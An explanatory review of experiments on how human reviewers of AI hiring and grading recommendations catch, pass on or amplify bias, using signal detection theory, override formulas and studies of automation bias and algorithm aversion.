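*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that changes a person's protected characteristics and close proxies to those of the advantaged group and then recalculates the score. In tests on public data, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the tool ranked highest would have found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership.

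Those figures make the tool look better than it is, because Barach counts people as harmed if the same kind of change would turn their rejection into an acceptance. Barach also found that correcting these decisions did not bring selection rates to legal parity, because some inputs classed as merit still acted as proxies. The job example has the same problem, since changing an applicant's group from B to A leaves the score at 57 if the tool treats reference letters as evidence of merit.

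### Hits, misses and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight using signal detection theory, which describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence. When a reviewer checks a recommendation, challenging an unfair one is a hit, letting an unfair one through is a miss, and challenging a fair one is a false alarm.

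The theory separates a reviewer's ability from their readiness to object. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell unfair recommendations from fair ones. The response threshold is how much evidence the reviewer wants before challenging a recommendation. If H is the share of unfair recommendations that the reviewer challenges and F is the share of fair ones, sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A reviewer who challenges fair and unfair recommendations equally often has a d′ of 0.

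Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are unfair, and a reviewer has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer correctly challenges 35 unfair recommendations, misses 15 and wrongly challenges 95 fair ones. The d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or about 1.8, which is well above chance. But only 27% of the challenges are correct, because there are 19 times as many fair recommendations as unfair ones.

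If every challenge led to an override, the review would leave 110 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without it. It would still do more good than harm if leaving an unfair recommendation in place were at least 2.7 times as bad as overriding a fair one. It would also be easier to justify if a challenge led only to a second look.

The same reviewer could do very different things with the same ability:

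| Response threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Unfair recommendations caught | Fair recommendations challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 30% | 45 | 285 |
| Medium | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 |
| High | 40% | 2% | 20 | 19 |

If a training course raises the hit rate from 70% to 90% but also raises false alarms from 10% to 30%, it has not improved anyone's judgement. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that common measures, such as accuracy and how often people agree with the system, can hide a shift in the threshold.

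These calculations depend on someone knowing which 50 recommendations are unfair. Langer and colleagues point out that an organisation must first choose a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a company that sells a hiring system and specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether a reviewer at the employer would have to accept that standard. Even a reviewer who did accept it could not apply it to one applicant, because a single recommendation has no selection rate.

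Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, measured how well people detect unjust decisions when they have a clear standard. The decisions were about pay rises and came from a fictional panel of supervisors, with no AI involved. Under the fair rule, an employee deserved a rise if the average of three scores was above 3.5. Participants first learned this rule by predicting decisions from employees' scores until they got 18 out of 20 right.

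In the first study, 247 people then judged 256 decisions, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores. The panel had refused rises to 32 women who deserved them and granted rises to 32 men who did not. Participants' average d′ was 1.66, which at their average threshold corresponds to catching about 75% of the unjust decisions and wrongly flagging about 16% of the just ones. All the cases were close calls, which made the task harder, but few reviewers of AI systems have such a simple rule to check against.

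### When unfair recommendations are rare

Rarity gives a reviewer a reason to demand more evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formula for the best threshold. In this setting, a reviewer should challenge a recommendation only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from an unfair one as from a fair one, with

β = (fair recommendations ÷ unfair recommendations) × (stakes in a fair case ÷ stakes in an unfair case).

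The stakes are the benefit of a correct decision plus the harm of a wrong one. With 950 fair recommendations, 50 unfair ones and equal stakes, β is 19. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.8 who followed this rule would catch only about 12 of the 50 unfair recommendations and raise about five false alarms. Missing most of the unfair recommendations would be a sensible response to the instructions. An employer that wants reviewers to catch more has to treat misses as the more serious mistake and accept more false alarms.

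The formula assumes that a reviewer's attention stays constant, but Gaube and colleagues note that people struggle to stay vigilant during long periods of passive monitoring. If only five recommendations in 1,000 are unfair, a reviewer who handles 20 files a week meets one about every ten weeks. At the earlier hit and false-alarm rates, about 97% of that reviewer's challenges would be mistaken, which is likely to discourage the reviewer from making more. Jakob and colleagues' results may overstate how well reviewers would do under these conditions, since a quarter of the decisions in their study were unjust and participants finished in under an hour on average.

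### Whether to hide protected characteristics

An employer can remove names, photographs, sex and ethnicity from the files that reviewers see. This leaves less in the files to trigger reviewers' own prejudices, though proxies such as a career break may remain. It also prevents reviewers from noticing that the system keeps rejecting people from the same group.

Jakob and colleagues' experiments suggest how much reviewers gain from seeing a person's sex. When the panel favoured men, participants needed slightly less evidence to flag a refusal to a woman or a rise for a man than to flag a refusal to a man or a rise for a woman. In a second study, this difference almost disappeared among participants who saw a panel that favoured women, but it did not reverse. These participants had partly learned the panel's real pattern but were still influenced by the stereotype that women are the victims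 of discrimination.

Another study replaced pay rises with placements in two equally desirable departments. The decisions followed the same kind of pattern by sex, but the pattern had no clear effect on participants' thresholds. People seem to learn a pattern more readily when they already expect it. Seeing people's characteristics may therefore help reviewers notice a familiar kind of discrimination but do little to help them notice an unexpected one, such as the higher risk of wrongful flags for Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's pilot.

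Employees' sex had a small influence, about 0.1 on the scale on which sensitivity was 1.66. Someone other than the reviewer can detect a pattern much better by comparing totals from a separate record of protected characteristics than the reviewer can from impressions. An employer that keeps such a record loses little by hiding most characteristics from the people who handle individual files. Disability is an exception, because a reviewer may need to know about it to see that a timed test was unfair to an applicant.

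### What reviewers may know that the system does not

The main argument for reviewing individual files is that a reviewer can have information that the system lacks. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes a teacher whose student keeps doing badly in exams. By talking to the student, the teacher learns of a learning disability or of younger siblings who need care, and can offer a later deadline or another form of assessment. A system that has only the marks treats this student like anyone else with the same marks. Call screeners at the child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, likewise hear details that their system's risk score does not include.

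Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may rely too much on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. But reviewers who have better information can reduce a disparity even if they can't see it. In the job example, suppose a reviewer telephones the referees of everyone who scores between 50 and 60. That range contains 14% of the qualified applicants from A and 31% of those from B, because the system underrates B. If the reviewer accepts 70% of these qualified applicants from each group, the overall acceptance rate for qualified applicants rises from 84% to 94% in A and from 58% to 79% in B. The gap falls from 26 percentage points to 14.

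This works only if the reviewer does not share the system's fault. If the way B's referees talk also puts the reviewer off, so that only 30% of B's applicants in that range succeed, B's overall rate rises to just 67% and the gap is as wide as before.

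## Why reviewers accept biased recommendations

Reviewers may accept a recommendation without adequate checking even when they have the evidence to reject it. This automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a definition of both by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice. For example, a recruiter might turn down a good applicant because of a low score. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. A welfare official, for instance, might overlook a mistake in a file because the system did not flag it.

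The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Autopilots made flying safer by sparing pilots hours of continuous attention, but *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* notes that automation can also reduce how often people cross-check information. Linda Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to think through all the evidence they have. Researchers also describe complacency, which is monitoring a machine less often than the job requires. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, both experts and novices become complacent, especially when a system is highly reliable. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention.

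*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured the effects of incorrect and missing alerts in software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Compared with working without alerts, correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

Those figures suggest that automation bias can turn a system's uneven accuracy into unequal treatment. Suppose doctors make 10 errors per 100 prescriptions without alerts, and the alerts are right for group A and wrong for group B. Errors fall to about 4 per 100 for A and rise to about 19 for B. If A makes up 95% of patients, the overall rate falls to about 5, so the hospital sees a large improvement even though the error rate for B nearly doubles.

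### Effort, authority, responsibility and anchoring

Accepting a recommendation is usually less work than replacing it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this affects reviewers' decisions, using 2,784 online participants who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a figure "according to the AI" and had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had written these figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, and the other half also had to type in the right one.

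Participants who had to type a replacement rejected fewer figures. They let more wrong figures stand but also changed fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group. In signal detection terms, the extra work mainly raised their threshold for rejecting a figure. An employer that demands a written reason for every override, and none for agreement, also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Fewer challenges did no net harm in this task, but they would in a review meant to catch discrimination if missing an unfair rejection is a more serious mistake than overturning a fair one.

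Lack of effort does not fully explain the errors that participants missed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. Participants caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A poorly chosen target variable is closer to the last kind of error, because a reviewer has to understand what the score measures to notice the problem.

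Reviewers may also defer to a recommendation because it comes from a machine. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI at least a week before the experiment. People with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is only a correlation, and the researchers had no survey answers for more than half the sample. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start of the experiment did not make participants noticeably more careful afterwards, possibly because they already had settled opinions about AI.

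*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* suggests that clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for evidence may be transferring responsibility for the decision to the system. The effect is reportedly strongest when the guidance is that a case is normal.

Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting it too little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Staff see its assessment first and then confirm or change it, without recording a judgement of their own. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its high-risk predictions prove correct (its positive predictive value).

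However, a high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias. Most prisoners may be plainly low-risk, in which case staff and system would agree even if they worked separately. To measure a recommendation's influence, researchers need to know what people decide without it.

### Choosing between equally good applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for racial bias in hiring. They recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had usable data from 528. Each participant filled vacancies in either high-status jobs, such as construction manager, or low-status jobs, such as housekeeper. There were eight jobs of each kind.

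For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations indicated race, and all the candidates were men. The researchers used four work histories that other people had rated similarly for quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped hide the study's purpose and showed which participants were paying attention.

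Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick either two white candidates and one other, or one white candidate and two others. The researchers measured how often white candidates were in the majority.

Participants completed the task four times, first without AI and then once each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, in random order. The moderate bias either matched the rate at which three real language models had preferred white candidates in a ranking test or reversed that preference. Under severe bias, the system recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The researchers simulated the recommendations and told participants only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient.

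The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 trials because participants had picked the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because of a mistake in how often early participants saw each group recommended, leaving 1,526 trials. The table shows how often the system favoured white candidates and how often participants chose a white majority.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: system | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: system | Low-status jobs: participants |
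|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Favoured neither group | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Always favoured the other group | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without AI, participants chose white and other candidates about equally often. When the system was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, their choices differed slightly from its recommendations, but for high-status jobs they still chose a majority from the favoured group about 90% of the time. The pattern was similar whether the other candidates were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

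The 90% refers to shortlists, and even a participant who followed the system completely had to include one candidate from the group it rejected. When the system always favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, participants selected about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others. That gives a selection-rate ratio of 0.58, compared with roughly 1 without AI. When the system moderately favoured white candidates, the ratio was about 0.71.

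The close match under moderate bias is an imprecise result. The 1,526 trials cover 12 combinations of job status and recommendation, an average of about 127 each, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. The evidence for the general effect of biased recommendations is stronger. Wilson and colleagues compared each of the eight biased conditions with no AI and with neutral recommendations, and 13 of those 16 comparisons showed a significant difference.

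A low opinion of the recommendations did not reliably protect people from being influenced by them. Participants who called them poor in quality were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose a white majority for high-status jobs when the system always favoured the other group. Those who called the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. This analysis was exploratory, but it fits the earlier finding about pay decisions that people learn a discriminatory pattern more readily when they already expect it.

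The study's main weakness is that all four serious candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the system's recommendation to break a tie without weakening their shortlist. Participants were also online workers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes and would never meet the people they chose. The experiment cannot show whether an experienced recruiter would reject a clearly better applicant on a system's advice.

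Close calls are common in hiring, though, and a system that breaks most ties in favour of one group discriminates even if every person it recommends is qualified. A reviewer looking at a single shortlist would see nothing wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how bias passes through review when the files give no strong reason to object, but weak evidence about what happens when they do.

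### Correcting a grade that is plainly wrong

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a student's exercise in their own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher that the suggested grade came from either a colleague or an AI system, chosen at random, and then asked what grade the work deserved.

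The outcome was the distance between the teacher's grade and the fair one.

| Suggested grade | Average distance, labelled human | Average distance, labelled AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 22% after adjustment for teachers' characteristics, compared with about 14% in the simple averages. The adjusted effect is less than a third of a point on the ten-point scale.

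The label explains only part of the uncorrected error. Teachers who believed a colleague had set the harsh grade still gave final grades that were, on average, 1.38 points from the fair one, almost half of the original three-point error. No group graded the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of this was anchoring. But many teachers accepted a mistake they could have found by counting correct answers.

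For lenient grades, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh grades largely to perceived ability, which they estimate explains 73% of it, and perceived responsibility, which they estimate explains 47%. The shares overlap because the researchers analysed each perception separately. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* quotes Rigissa Megalokonomou as saying that people read an AI's strictness as competence but give it less credit when it is lenient. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, so they may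 have been justifying that choice. They also rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Those ratings are hard to reconcile with the claim that teachers deferred to the AI because they thought it more competent.

The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It was small or absent among older and less confident teachers. The researchers advise caution because the estimates for some of these groups overlap. Still, the result gives employers no reason to assume that their most technically confident staff will be their best reviewers.

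The experiment tested whether people correct mistakes, and did not directly test discrimination between groups. It is relevant because a system that underrates one group, as in the job example, makes harsh mistakes about that group. Reviewers who trust a strict machine more than a strict colleague would leave more of those mistakes in place, even if they had no prejudice of their own. They would also have a harder task than the teachers, since nobody gives them a list of the errors in the score.

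### Changing the wrong recommendations

Some reviewers intervene often and still miss the cases that matter. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict American pupils' results in a national maths test. Each pupil's short profile included characteristics such as race, family background and favourite subject. Participants chose to receive predictions from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected predictions that were almost identical across the two sources, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

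Being able to change a model's prediction made participants more willing to use the model. Those who had to submit the prediction unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, while those who could change the prediction chose the model 73% of the time.

Participants who could intervene did so in 63% of cases, so they were not simply approving every prediction. They changed the model's predictions as often as the other person's, but by a smaller amount. Human review made the predictions slightly worse, with final answers on average 18.0 percentiles from the pupil's true result, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not change anything.

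Sele and Chugunova then looked separately at the worst quarter of recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better ones. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the others. The source of the recommendation made no difference to this pattern.

A likely reason is that participants had the same information as the model. A prediction is badly wrong when a pupil does much better or worse than the profile suggests, and a person who reads only the profile will probably be misled in the same way. Participants also received no feedback, so they could not learn which predictions to doubt. Many reviewers work under both conditions. A loan officer who sees only the inputs to a credit score, and never learns what happened to rejected applicants, has little basis for deciding which scores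 to change.

### Bias that remains after the system is gone

Reviewers may also learn to repeat a system's mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the rest a majority of light cells did. In the first two experiments, a simulated AI system gave correct advice on 50 of 60 images but was wrong on every image with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

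Those images were not hard to classify. In the first experiment, students without the system misclassified an average of 0.7 of the ten, compared with 2.2 among students who used it. In the second, people who used the system got 35% of such images wrong. They still got 18% wrong after the researchers removed it, compared with 5% among people who had never used it. The former users were also more likely to extend the system's mistake to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never given advice.

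The third experiment varied whether people worked with the system first or alone first. Those who began with the system misclassified 37% of the critical images while using it and 33% afterwards, when they worked without it. Those who began alone misclassified 7%, but this rose to 37% once they received the system's advice, so practising the task unaided did not protect them. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the advice.

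The experiments used tissue samples rather than job applicants, and tested only what people did shortly after using the system. However, other studies had similar results. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI became more biased themselves in several kinds of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced the influence of the system's mistakes but did not remove it.

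If the same thing happens in decisions about people, reviewers will stay biased for some time after a biased system is fixed. After an employer switches off a faulty hiring tool, its recruiters may continue to mark down applicants from the same groups. If engineers then use those recruiters' decisions to train a replacement, the new tool can learn the old bias.

### Experts and realistic tasks

Most of these participants were students or online workers, and people who do a task for a living may behave differently. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counted nine studies of AI advice that found automation bias and four that found little or none. Five of the studies that found it used online workers, on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise on tasks that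 were not part of their work. Three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of automation bias. All four studies that found little or none also used experts on realistic tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many participants had no incentive to check the advice properly. Their comparison is rough, because the subtotals add up to ten studies rather than nine, and counting studies gives a small experiment the same weight as a large one. Experts also differ from online workers in both knowledge and motivation, and the count cannot separate their effects. The Greek teachers are a partial exception. They were professionals doing a familiar task, but the student was invented and the grade affected nobody.

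Some professionals rely too little on AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average, although more information about the patient did. This resembles algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results.

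Giving a system too little weight does not stop its bias from getting through. Suppose a reviewer combines the system's score with an independent assessment:

final judgement = w × system's score + (1 − w) × reviewer's own assessment

where w is the weight on the system. If the system underrates an applicant from group B by eight points and the reviewer's own assessment is fair, the final judgement is 8w points too low. A reviewer who sets w at 0.5 passes on four points of the bias. One who distrusts the system and sets w at 0.25 still passes on two.

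The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as statistically independent of their own information, a mistake that may matter more for discrimination. In the job example, a reviewer who is also unimpressed by B's reference letters may think this confirms the AI's score, even though both judgements rest on the same misleading evidence.

Reviewers can distrust an AI system and still check its recommendations carelessly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people responded too little to AI predictions overall, but made less effort when the AI was confident. A system can be confident and wrong about a group that was rare in its training data. Reviewers who behave like the fact-checkers would examine those cases least carefully.

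## How reviewers' own preferences shape their overrides

If reviewers accept too many biased recommendations, an employer might ask them to override more often. Whether that reduces discrimination depends on whom the overrides favour. For any group,

final selection rate = s(1 − v) + (1 − s)u

where s is the share of the group that the system accepts, v is the share of those acceptances that reviewers reverse, and u is the share of the group's rejections that they reverse. The part before the plus sign counts people whom the system accepted and the reviewers kept. The part after it counts people whom the reviewers rescued.

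Suppose a hiring system accepts 50% of applicants from group A and 35% from group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.70. If reviewers reverse 20% of B's rejections and 5% of its acceptances, B's final acceptance rate is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.65 × 0.20, or 46.3%. The table compares this with other ways of overriding.

| What reviewers do | Final rate, A | Final rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every recommendation | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0.70 |
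| Reverse 5% of everything | 50.0% | 36.5% | 0.73 |
| Rescue 20% of B's rejections, reverse 5% of everything else | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.925 |
| Rescue 10% of A's rejections and 2% of B's, reverse 5% of all acceptances | 52.5% | 34.6% | 0.66 |

Reviewers who reverse 5% of recommendations regardless of group override almost as often as reviewers who favour group A, who change 5.3% of all recommendations if the groups are the same size. The even-handed reviewers narrow the disparity slightly while the others widen it, so an employer that tracks only the number of overrides cannot tell which kind of reviewer it has.

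Even-handed reversals narrow the gap slightly, but this has little to do with fairness. When reviewers treat both groups alike, the gap between the final rates is the system's gap multiplied by (1 − v − u). Reversing 5% of all decisions multiplies the 15-point gap by 0.9, which leaves 13.5 points. If reviewers pick those cases arbitrarily, they are replacing some of the system's decisions with random ones. Reversing half of all decisions this way would close the gap completely but make the system useless.

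To equalise the rates without changing how they treat A, the reviewers would have to overturn about 26% of B's rejections. The formula does not show whether those candidates deserve to be reinstated, which depends on what the reviewers know and what they want from a candidate.

### Professionals with a fair AI and a discriminatory one

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They tested whether people correct a discriminatory AI system and whether a fair system makes people's decisions less discriminatory.

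The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries to act as applicants. Each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, and managed 61 on average. Each also decided how much to repay on a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300. They could repay any amount or nothing, and on average chose to repay 108 points.

The researchers used these results to train a discriminatory and a fair AI for each task. The discriminatory versions used age, education, income, an interview score, sex and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers first tried to make the fair versions by reweighting the data, as Amsterdam had done, but could not protect sex and nationality at the same time, so they left both out. "Fair" here means only that the AI did not use those two characteristics, since income or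 education could still have acted as proxies.

The HR professionals then chose whom to hire, and the bankers chose whom to lend to, from 12 pairs of applicants each. They earned more if their chosen applicant did more sums or repaid more. Before choosing, they all stated which characteristics mattered to them and which kind of applicant they preferred. Of these participants, 460 chose without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the discriminatory one.

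The researchers warned users of the discriminatory AI that its grades took sex and nationality into account, so relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair AI that relying on it would ensure they did not discriminate on protected characteristics. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic as well as an overall grade. A user of the discriminatory AI could therefore see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman, which is far more than most reviewers can see in a single case.

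The researchers had expected participants to follow the fair AI more often, but participants followed both AIs equally. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The warning also did not affect participants' opinions of the AIs, which they rated as equally fair and equally accurate. Participants who said they relied on the AI did not follow it noticeably more than those who said they did not.

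Even this weak influence moved choices towards the AI's bias. Without AI, participants on average favoured Germans and women, although 51% had said they preferred men. Those with the discriminatory AI chose fewer Italians. The change was larger among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when they worked alone.

The effect on women is less certain. Gaudeul and colleagues' conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that women's advantage disappeared with the fair AI and became a disadvantage with the discriminatory one. In the full report's detailed results, across all participants, both AIs reduced discrimination against men. Among male participants, the discriminatory AI turned a bias against men into a bias against women.

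Participants' own preferences influenced their choices whichever AI they used. Those who had more strongly preferred women or Italians at the start chose them more often. German participants remained biased against Italians when they used the fair AI.

A fair AI could in theory make such preferences more damaging. Gaudeul and colleagues give the example of an employer who will hire a woman only if her work is at least two points better than a man's. If her work actually merits a 7 and his a 6, an accurate AI shows that her lead is only one point, and the employer hires the man. Without the AI, the employer might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire her. In the experiment, however, preferences had about as much influence with an AI as without one.

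### Aversion or indifference

The professionals would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. HR staff advised by either AI hired people who did about 60 sums on average, compared with 59 when staff chose alone. Always hiring the recommended person would have raised the average to 61 with the fair AI and 65 with the discriminatory one. Bankers recovered between 107 and 110 points in every group, but could have recovered 115 or 120 by following the AI. These potential gains may be overstated, because the researchers did not keep separate data for testing the models. Still, the discriminatory AI was more rewarding to follow, so an employer that judged reviewers only by results would encourage them to accept the AI's bias.

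Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, rejecting advice that would have served them better, and found no automation bias. The lost earnings fit that description, but people who actively distrusted the AI would have picked its favourite less than half the time. A figure of 55% looks more like indifference. If a share f of choices follow the AI and coin tosses decide the rest, then

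f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.55

and f is 10%. The participants may also have had little idea what predicts success at sums or honesty with loans, since their unaided choices were no better than picking applicants at random.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why some of them discounted the advice. They thought they were better than an AI at judging people case by case, and doubted it could rate an interview. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. People who volunteer for a follow-up interview may be unusually interested in the subject, so these answers are weak evidence about the other 1,398.

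EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary by the Commission's own researchers, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this, although ignoring a discriminatory system does reduce the effect of its bias. In the invented hiring example, reviewers who reversed 45% of the system's decisions at random would shrink the gap from 15 points to 1.5. But the employer would lose whatever the system did well, and reviewers who ignore a system rarely do so at random, so their own preferences decide more of the cases.

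### Why one experiment found 90% and another 55%

In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, when the system was severely biased, participants chose a majority from the group it favoured about 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' leanings on workplace matters, cites that result as evidence that people mirror a biased AI's preferences. The professionals in Italy and Germany seem to have done the opposite.

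The two figures have almost the same baseline, since participants without AI chose a white majority for high-status jobs about half the time. By the coin-toss calculation above, 90% means people followed the system in 80% of cases, compared with 10% for the professionals. So the difference between the experiments is real, and the choices people faced are the most likely explanation.

In Wilson's study, the AI's advice could break a tie between equally good candidates. But the applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in age, education, income and interview score, and the professionals had just said how much each factor mattered to them.

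How often a recommendation decides a reviewer's choice can depend heavily on how much the reviewer's other impressions of the candidates vary. Suppose a recommendation adds 10 points to a reviewer's impression of one of two candidates. Apart from the recommendation, the reviewer's impressions of the two differ by a normally distributed amount that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The recommended candidate then comes out ahead 89% of the time. If the standard deviation is 80 points, because the candidates differ in many ways that the reviewer cares about, the same 10 points put the recommended candidate ahead only 55% of the time.

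A tenfold difference in spread is probably too large to be the full explanation, so the professionals probably also gave the advice less weight. They may have trusted their own judgement more than online workers did. They could also see how the AI had graded each characteristic, which showed them where they disagreed with it. The warning is a less likely reason, because people who were reassured about the fair AI followed its advice no more often.

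The experiments also measured different things. Under severe bias in Wilson's study, every recommendation favoured the same group, so following the AI meant discriminating by race. In the Commission's experiment, sex and nationality were two of the six inputs to the discriminatory AI's grade, and the fair AI did not use them. A participant could follow the grade because of the interview score, or reject it for a reason unrelated to discrimination.

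No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Results also vary widely between studies. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions about defendants in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. An employer cannot assume that its own reviewers will agree with an AI system as often as reviewers in another setting did. The hiring experiment is the closer guide if the employer's shortlists contain many near-ties. The employer has more reason to worry about reviewers' views if those views are firm and the candidates differ a great deal.

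### Believing advice that fits a stereotype

In the Commission's experiment, the AI's advice and people's own preferences each influenced their choices separately. A professional who already preferred men would agree with the discriminatory AI more often, even if its advice influenced everyone equally. Selective adherence is a stronger effect, in which people give a recommendation more weight because it matches their stereotypes or preferences.

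Selective adherence can create a disparity even when the system has none. If the system accepts 40% of each group, and reviewers overturn 10% of group A's rejections but no decisions about group B, the final acceptance rates are 46% for A and 40% for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's falls from 1 to 0.87.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments on this by public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. In the first study, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias, though their comparison could not detect people relying too much on both kinds of advice.

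Their second study repeated the test and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Again, the algorithm had no special influence. But participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Training reviewers to be wary of machines would not address this problem, because the stereotype also affects how they respond to human advice.

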